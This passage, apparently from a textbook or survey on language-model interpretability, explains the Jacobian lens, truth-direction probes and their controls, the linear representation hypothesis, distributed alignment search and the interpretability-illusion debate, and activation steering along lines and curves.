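According to Pham and colleagues, the usual practice for steering is to compute one mean difference for each layer and token position, then select one, often the one with the strongest effect. With 30 layers and five positions, there are 150 candidates, so the selected direction needs a test on held-out prompts.

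### The Jacobian lens

The mean difference and the probe start from texts that express a concept. Another approach starts from the model's output and looks for a direction at an earlier layer that makes a given word more likely. The crudest choice is the word's own unembedding vector. This is the vocabulary projection mentioned earlier, usually called the logit lens, and it works poorly far from the output because later layers transform their input.

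Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Each number in it is the change in one entry of the final residual stream per small change in one entry at layer ℓ. They average it over a thousand prompts, over positions t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

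The direction for a token is its unembedding vector multiplied by J_ℓ. The dot product of this direction with an activation estimates how much the activation raises the token's score, at the current position or later in the text. Ranking all tokens by this dot product gives a list of words for any activation. J_ℓ is averaged over prompts because the derivative on a single prompt mixes a general tendency to output "spider" with effects specific to that prompt's use of spiders.

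Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lists made little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just predicted the next token. In the layers between, they often included words for things that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, the list for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" included "spider".

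To find out whether the model uses this intermediate step, they exchanged it for another. Let V hold the two directions, for "spider" and "ant", and let c hold the amounts of each in the activation h, which one gets by multiplying h by the pseudoinverse of V. The patched activation is

h + V · (c with its two entries exchanged − c)

If the activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything outside those two directions the same. After this swap at every token position, the model's top answer went from 8 to 6. In trained subspace swaps, by contrast, the directions to exchange are learned.

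They repeated the test on 50 such two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the directions for the intermediate step, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the directions for the answers, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and computes the number of legs afterwards. If the intermediate swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

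Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for each intermediate concept as a difference of means, then split it into a sum of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the vector's variance. Swapping only that part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions, about as often as swapping the lens directions themselves. Swapping the much larger remainder redirected it in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the concept's lens components at their original values. At least for this kind of question, most of a difference of means may contribute little to the intended effect.

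Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent together, as expected if many later parts of the model read the same direction. But the swaps were less dependable over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. Only 76 succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps failed more often when the original concept had scored low in the lens, and swaps between numbers had the lowest success rate.

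A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high in the lens whatever the question. When the model had to name a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the same replacement. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position brought performance on two-step reasoning close to zero in the most severe version, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

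Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and the results about directions don't depend on the comparison.

The lens has an advantage in some of these tests because its directions are defined as those that change which words the model outputs. Unsurprisingly, then, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changes which sport the model outputs. The spider test is stronger evidence because the model never has to output "spider".

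The lens also covers only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Some lists remain unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the early layers lack such content or the lens misses it. They found that the logit lens, which needs no averaging over prompts, captured much of the same structure, though less reliably in earlier layers.

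## Testing whether a direction tracks the concept

A probe or a difference of means yields a direction for any two sets of texts, whether or not the model represents the property the researcher had in mind. Suppose a probe separates true statements about cities ("The city of Paris is in France") from false ones ("The city of Paris is in Japan") with hardly any errors. Its direction may represent truth, or it may instead represent how likely the statement is to appear in text or how often the two places are mentioned together, since both are also higher for the true statements.

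### Reading texts and tokens

The quickest check is to compute the dot product of the direction with activations from a large collection of texts and read the texts with the highest values. For the city probe, these would probably be well-known facts, which are both true and likely, so they wouldn't show which of the two the probe tracks. Top examples also come from only one extreme of the range. A direction that tracks whether nouns are plural in ordinary sentences might reach its highest values only in lists of animals, and someone who read only those texts would label it too narrowly.

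It is safer to draw texts from across the full range of values along the direction and have someone who can't see those values judge which texts express the concept. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted whole sets of activations from Meta's LLaMA-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) along the two directions in which each set varied most. In the smallest model, statements comparing two numbers grouped by surface features, such as the word "eighty", rather than by truth. When they took activations from a statement's last word instead of its full stop, statements ending in "China" sometimes grouped together, whether true or false.

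One can also apply the logit lens to the direction, using the unembedding to list the tokens whose scores the direction raises most. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE" and applied the unembedding to activations just before the answer. The top tokens were words such as "true" and "True". But these activations encode the answer the model is about to give, and the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers.

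Every direction, even a random one, produces such a list of top-matching tokens. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If its unembedding vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for a random direction would still have a cosine of about 0.15. Researchers should therefore compare a direction's top matches with those of random directions before drawing strong conclusions from them.

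### Telling truth from likely text

Negation separates truth from likelihood. The table shows what a probe that had learned "likely text" would do:

| Statement | True? | Likely? | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | True |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | No | No | False |
| The city of Paris is not in France | No | Yes | True |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | False |

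The probe labels every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one wrongly. Its AUC on negated statements would be 0, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Most probes will have learned a mixture. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The association between the city and the country then equals t · p. If the probe gives truth the weight a and association the weight b, its score is

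a · t + b · t · p = t · (a + b · p)

With a = 1 and b = 3, true affirmative statements score 4 and false ones −4, while true negated statements score −2 and false ones 2. Affirmative statements alone can't reveal that the scores are reversed for negated ones, because their own scores depend only on the sum a + b. If the training set also contains negated statements, association is wrong half the time, so giving it weight doesn't improve the fit.

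Marks and Tegmark built sets of statements in which the true statements are not always the more likely text. For affirmative statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on statements about what Spanish words mean, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on sets where the two are negatively correlated.

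Probes trained on truth transferred much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", labelled over 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly. A probe for likely text would also do well on those statements, so the stronger evidence that the models represent more than plausibility is that the likelihood probes failed on negated statements. Adding negated statements about cities to the training set mainly improved transfer to negated statements about Spanish words.

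Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. They also found that a direction based on how likely text is can shift a model's judgments of truth. They added mean-difference directions to activations in LLaMA-2-13B while it judged Spanish statements, and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. The direction from affirmative and negated city statements reached 0.85, and the direction from likely and unlikely text reached 0.70. They could not explain why the likelihood direction worked so well, though the high correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish set may be part of the reason.

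### Truth directions in newer models

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers.

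They also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of two directions explained: one that reverses when a statement is negated, and a general one that doesn't. At layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. In the formula above, b is larger than a in the early layers and then shrinks. Marks and Tegmark had observed the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false were opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally the same.

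This may explain some of the disagreement about negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenged earlier reports that probes fail on negated statements, and hypothesised that success depends more on the model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper's probes generalised well across logical transformations such as negation but less well to harder question sets. The paper used layers 12 and 13 for the Llama 2 models, which are later than the layers where Poulis and colleagues found the reversal in Llama 3.1. It also counted any AUC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

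Probes for simple facts did not transfer to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where comparing two facts is enough, had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because longer lists also make the statements longer, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

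In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the others. Nearly all of them failed (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to a science question after a user with impressive credentials states a different one.

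The probes did equally poorly, with an AUC of 0.55, on another set in which a prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies here, because they went against what the user expected. A probe for literal truth should therefore have ranked the statements backwards, with an AUC near 0, so the result suggests that the probes didn't consistently follow either literal truth or the user's expectations.

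A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on all of them. This shows that these sets share a direction, but not that the direction would detect a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that training on a broad range of lies never guarantees that a probe will cover every kind.

They also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. It explained 56% of the variation in AUC between pairs of sets. Weighting it by the covariance Σ of the test activations raised this to 98%:

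(w_A · Σ w_B) / √( (w_A · Σ w_A) · (w_B · Σ w_B) )

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test texts. If probe B was trained on that kind of text and is almost always right, a probe that agrees with it should be right too, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. The formula is still useful, because the ordinary cosine gives thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary as much weight as the rest.

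### Random labels

A probe may also score well because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because these tags are random, the activations should not encode them, so the probe has to memorise them.

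selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate, but the large MLP can memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

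The control task has flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the task unnaturally simple. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops sharply when the activations come from a randomly initialised network. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how well the activations preserve word identity.

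Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the random labels have to suit the data. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city statements with activations of 4,096 entries. With more entries than examples, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of its training set perfectly. But if the labels are completely random, its accuracy on new statements will be about 50%, so selectivity subtracts about the same amount from every result and adds no information.

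A better control keeps whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one to test probes that predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well from the position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

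### The text alone, and an untrained network

A probe can succeed because the wording of the text reveals the answer. To check for this, researchers can train a classifier on the words without using the model. The word-counting classifier in *AxBench* is an example.

Such a shortcut can classify every statement in a dataset correctly. For statements like "x is larger than y", a classifier can give each number word a weight equal to its value when it comes first, and minus its value when it comes second. The score is x − y, which is positive exactly when the statement is true. This classifier ignores the word "larger", so it gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the "larger than" and "smaller than" sets, as expected if the activations mainly encoded x − y. In the 70-billion-parameter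 model, they separated along a common direction, which x − y can't explain. For statements about which country a city is in, Marks and Tegmark removed a simpler shortcut by choosing the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a classifier could have learned that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

Another control is an untrained network with the same architecture as the model but random weights. It can mix and pass on information about the input, but it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to SAEs, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights.

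They scored 100 features from each SAE with a common automated method. One language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes an explanation. A language model then receives the explanation and texts with some tokens marked, and must pick out the texts where the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. If it picks correctly, the explanation gets a high score.

In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. These scores were close to chance only when every token received a new random embedding each time it occurred. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

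The likely reason is that a random network still preserves which token it received. An SAE can then learn a feature for the token "Paris", and "activates on the word Paris" is an accurate explanation. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p_i is the share of the activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

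A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks but generally stayed lower in random ones. Features active on many tokens may be more abstract, but high entropy doesn't establish this, because the version with ever-changing embeddings also had high entropy. Heap and colleagues show that a high explanation score can't establish that a feature comes from learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training.

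### What it means for a concept to be a direction

All these tests assume that models represent concepts as directions in the first place, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave precise versions of it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). Let λ be the final activation after some text, and γ(y) the unembedding vector of the token y. For the concept "male or female", their three versions are:

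- **Subspace.** Changing only the concept moves the unembedding vector in one direction, so γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) are positive multiples of the same vector γ_W.
- **Measurement.** A linear function of λ gives the log-odds of the concept: log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = α · (λ · γ_W), where α is a positive number that depends on the pair of words.
- **Intervention.** Adding a vector λ_W to λ makes "queen" likelier relative to "king", but doesn't change the odds for concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the next word is English or French.

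Measurement follows from the subspace version, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal the difference between their logits, λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). Intervention generally requires a different vector. Suppose γ_W is (1, 0) and the direction for "French instead of English" is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of both "female" and "French" by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "female" by 1 and leaves those of "French" unchanged.

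Under certain assumptions, Park and colleagues obtain λ_W by multiplying γ_W by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Ostermann and colleagues report that Park's group found such representations for a wide range of concepts in LLaMA-2. The definitions concern the last layer, where the unembedding gives the vectors a clear meaning. Most research on truth studies the middle layers, and applying the hypothesis there extends it beyond these definitions.

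Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, call a network's activations linear if the activation for two things together is the sum of the activations for each, and doubling the amount of something doubles its activation. In an image network, they found that the activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activation for a picture of both. They also argue that linearity should be expected if a network solves a classification task as well as possible and its activations preserve all the variables behind the data, because the activations are then a linear function of those variables. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately.

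### Circles and curves

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues described features that need more than one direction. They found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. An idealised version places day k at

( cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7) )

Counting two days forward then means turning by two sevenths of a circle, and the step from Sunday to Monday is the same as any other. No single direction can show this order. With Monday at k = 0, for example, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. A probe for each day might work well, and an SAE might find seven features with sensible labels, but neither would reveal the circle unless someone compared the directions.

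A model can represent a quantity with many values along a curve that bends through many dimensions, as one Claude model does with the number of characters in a line of text. A straight line between two points on such a curve passes through activations that the model rarely produces, so some researchers steer along the curve instead.

Some features are represented as circles or curves, so not every feature is one direction. These representations can still be linear in a weaker sense, in which a day's position on the circle occupies two dimensions of the residual stream and other information is added to it.

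### Would a complete catalogue explain the model?

There are several reasons to doubt the strong form of the hypothesis, which is that everything a model computes with is a direction and that each direction has a meaning people can state. If this were true, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole model, and people could search the list for dangerous features.

A feature's label may not explain how the feature works. A feature labeled "Arabic" might respond to Arabic letters or depend on grammar, and the label would fit either case. Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but nobody would identify the counter from the texts that increase its value without knowing about the repetition.

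A longer list of features can also be less informative. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, it needs six directions, but a large enough SAE might learn nine features, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Each label would be accurate, but the list would hide the fact that the model combines separate directions for colour and shape.

Finally, a system can behave as if it knew something that it doesn't represent anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a search through many continuations favoured it. The program stores the move but may not store the reason in any single place. Language models may not do anything like this search, so the example shows only that a catalogue of directions could be incomplete. It doesn't weaken evidence that a particular concept, such as truth in simple statements, has a direction.

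Ostermann and colleagues argue more modestly that steering needs only approximately linear structure, stable enough for adding a vector to have a predictable effect. They acknowledge that the hypothesis may not hold for every concept, layer or model, and that some claims about representations become empty if linearity is relaxed too far. Their position is reasonable for detecting or influencing a known concept, and the truth probes that work within their own domain support it. It does not address the objection to catalogues, since a direction can be useful without belonging to a complete list. Their claim that steering works robustly across concepts and models seems too strong, because even the best steering vector in *AxBench* did much worse than prompting.

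## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction can separate positive from negative film reviews on every control set without playing any part in how the model classifies them. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers change the activation along it and check whether the output changes as expected for a direction that represents sentiment.

### Adding, projecting out and swapping

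Let h be an activation and v a direction of length one, so that v · h is the activation's coordinate along v. There are three common interventions, one of which has two versions:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Adding a multiple of the direction | h + αv |
| Projecting out, to zero | h − (v · h) v |
| Projecting out, to the mean coordinate μ | h − (v · h − μ) v |
| Swapping in the coordinate of another prompt, h′ | h + (v · h′ − v · h) v |

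Suppose positive reviews have a coordinate of 9 and negative ones a coordinate of 7. Adding 2v moves a negative review to 9, but it moves a positive one to 11, which no review normally reaches. Swapping gives the negative review the positive one's coordinate. Projecting to the mean sets both to 8, so the coordinate no longer distinguishes them. Projecting to zero also removes the difference, but it moves the negative review by 7 and the positive one by 9, although they differ by only 2. If the model then judges reviews badly, this may be because later layers have never received a coordinate near zero.

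If adding v makes the model classify a negative review as positive, later layers respond to v. They may not rely on it for ordinary text, where the coordinate along v varies less. Projecting out v tests whether they do, though a model that still classifies reviews well may hold the same information in a second direction. The most specific prediction comes from swapping the coordinate along v between two prompts, because the answer should become the one that fits the other prompt. Swapping along every direction at once is ordinary activation patching.

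### Controls for all three

Any large enough change to an activation will change the output, so researchers compare the direction with random directions that move the activation by the same distance. When adding a direction, they use the same α. When projecting out or swapping, they need to rescale the random change, because activations usually differ little along a random direction.

Random directions are a weak control. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a random direction barely overlaps with any particular direction that later layers use. A difference of means computed from the same reviews with shuffled labels is a stronger control, because it tends to point where the activations vary most. The direction of a rival concept is stronger still. Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction shifted LLaMA-2-13B's truth judgments nearly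 as much as their truth direction did, which a comparison with random directions would not have shown.

Researchers should test a range of values for the strength α, including negative ones, since subtracting a sentiment direction should make reviews seem worse. They should also apply the same change to unrelated text, such as recipes, and measure how much the model's predictions change, for example with KL divergence. If the predictions change as much on recipes as on reviews, the direction affects more than sentiment. Researchers should check fluency too, as *AxBench* does.

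### A swap that works along an unused direction

A direction can pass these tests even though the model doesn't use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

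Let x be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Coordinate 1 carries x but does not affect the output. Coordinate 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The network passes x to the output through coordinate 3.

Now we replace the positive review's coordinate along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the negative review's. This changes the coordinate from 1/√2 to −1/√2, which adds −√2 · v = (−1, −1, 0). The first two coordinates go from (1, 0) to (0, −1), while coordinate 3, the one the network uses, stays at 1. The output still flips, to 2 · (−1) + 1 = −1.

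The two reviews differ along the diagonal because of coordinate 1, and the diagonal affects the output because of coordinate 2. Swapping the value along the diagonal therefore changes the output, even though swapping either coordinate alone does not. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

The other two interventions give the same false result. Projecting out the diagonal turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 0 for every x, as if the network had lost the sentiment. Adding −√2 · v to the positive review flips the output, as the swap did. All three interventions create activations that no input can produce, because coordinate 2 is always 0 in a normal run.

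### Distributed alignment search

Researchers are especially likely to find such directions when they train them to have an effect. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the main method for this, distributed alignment search (DAS), in 2023. It starts from a simple algorithm that the model might be following. For the indirect-object task, the algorithm could first determine whether the repeated name came first or second, and then output the other name. One chooses a place in the model and a number of dimensions. Gradient descent then adjusts a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of V, and swaps the coordinates of prompt A into prompt B:

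h_B + V Vᵀ (h_A − h_B)

Training rewards the output that the algorithm would give if its intermediate result came from prompt A and everything else from prompt B. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps that produce this output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find where GPT-2 small represents the order of the names. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to heads in layers 9 and 10, which copy the right name. The researchers trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the neurons of layer 8's MLP. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task from that MLP. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues then repeated each swap using only the part of the direction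 that later layers can read. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that the three main copying heads read.

| What they swapped | Drop in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
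| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A drop above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Swapping the activation along the MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, but swapping all the neurons at once slightly increased it. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in both comparisons. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the copying heads' attention from one name to the other. This is independent evidence that those heads read the residual stream direction.

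Overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the MLP result, since the test prompts used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They acknowledge that the result could also be described as two directions for name order in the MLP whose effects normally cancel. They consider this implausible because, by their argument, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would contain such a pair.

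### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks arrange information, because activations can also vary along directions that later layers don't read.

They mainly argue that the test also rejects a sound direction. In the small network, the network uses coordinate 3, so v = (0, 0, 1) should pass. The output depends on h only through its dot product with (0, 2, 1), and the part of v along (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we swap only this part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

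The same calculation for the illusory diagonal leaves 40%, so here the test ranks the unused direction above the used one. The 20% also depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length one would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling removes the illusion, because both directions then keep their full effect. This network has only one output number, and therefore only one readable direction, so the test cannot separate the two. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, and there the test did separate the two directions.

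Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They interpret an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find the variable, and point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a drop still matters when several components contribute to the answer. The two groups largely agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

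Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. One such direction makes a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many directions could produce a single answer like this, and a direction that does so might not work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on different ones.

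Comparing a swap of the direction with a swap of the component's full activation is a useful check. If swapping the direction changes the answer but swapping the full activation that contains it does not, the first swap has probably activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Maps that do the work themselves

DAS can only rotate the activations, so it can't isolate a variable that the model encodes along a curve. One extension uses a second neural network to transform the activation, swaps coordinates in the transformed version, and then reverses the transformation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that without limits on this transformation, called an alignment map, a successful swap is no longer evidence about the model.

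A flexible enough map could identify which input produced an activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate result, and after the swap return an activation that leads to the right output. The map would then be carrying out the algorithm, and the model would only have to produce different activations for different inputs. In the paper's experiments, non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights.

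Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but misses whatever the model encodes non-linearly. Researchers can partly address this by reporting how complex a map has to be to succeed. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so success with a simple map is better evidence than success with a complex one. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the accuracy comes from the map.

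### Two features for green

When directions come from a dictionary, several features may look equally suitable, and the question is which of them the model uses. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two transcoder features in similar middle layers were active on the same token. Both were most active on code about the colour green, and both mainly raised the scores of tokens for "green". Inhibiting the first left the answer unchanged, while inhibiting the second changed it from "Green" to "Red".

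The two features differ in which later features they affect. The first connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as #6dbe5b, and the second to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The first should therefore matter when the prompt calls for a hex code, so the team asked for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Finding no effect on one prompt doesn't show that a feature has no use.

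To test whether these connections predict effects more generally, the team assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different descriptions of them. The team rescaled the rank of the feature that changed the answer from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing averages 0.5.

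| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it raises most | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The team chose which downstream features to list by weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together, which removes connections that never matter on real text. Adding these features to the usual descriptions improved the rank from 0.446 to 0.355. The usual descriptions alone did little better than guessing, but the team had chosen groups in which those descriptions look alike. With only ten groups, this is suggestive at most, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

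### Why steering works on one prompt and not another

Even a direction that the model uses can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that steering adds a constant to the log-odds of a concept. If later layers compute the log-odds as w · h + b, where h is the activation, adding m · d to h changes them by m · (w · d), whatever the prompt. This may partly explain why the effect varies, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%.

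The effect on the probability therefore depends on the probability before steering, as it does for any change in logits. If the vector adds 2 to the log-odds, a probability of 50% rises to 88%, but one of 0.1% rises only to 0.7%. A researcher who tested only the second prompt might conclude that the direction does nothing. Starting from 5%, adding the vector once, twice or three times raises the probability to 28%, 74% or 96%.

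Examples in the prompt also change the log-odds, and the proposal is that the two effects add up. With N examples,

log-odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

where b reflects the starting odds and the exponent (this α isn't the steering strength) makes each further example count for less. One of the tests used sentences from financial news with the sentiment labels switched around, so that Llama 3.1 8B had to learn from examples what each label now meant. Steering and examples combined roughly as the formula predicts. In five other sets of questions, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

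These fits use averages over many prompts, so they are less informative about any single prompt. The relationship also no longer holds at large steering strengths. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect.

### Steering along a curve

Other failures occur when the model represents a concept as a circle or curve. If the seven days of the week are idealised as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has its midpoint only 0.22 from the centre, so a path along it misses Tuesday and Wednesday.

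Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or a straight line. Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any single day.

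They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far each path strayed from it:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

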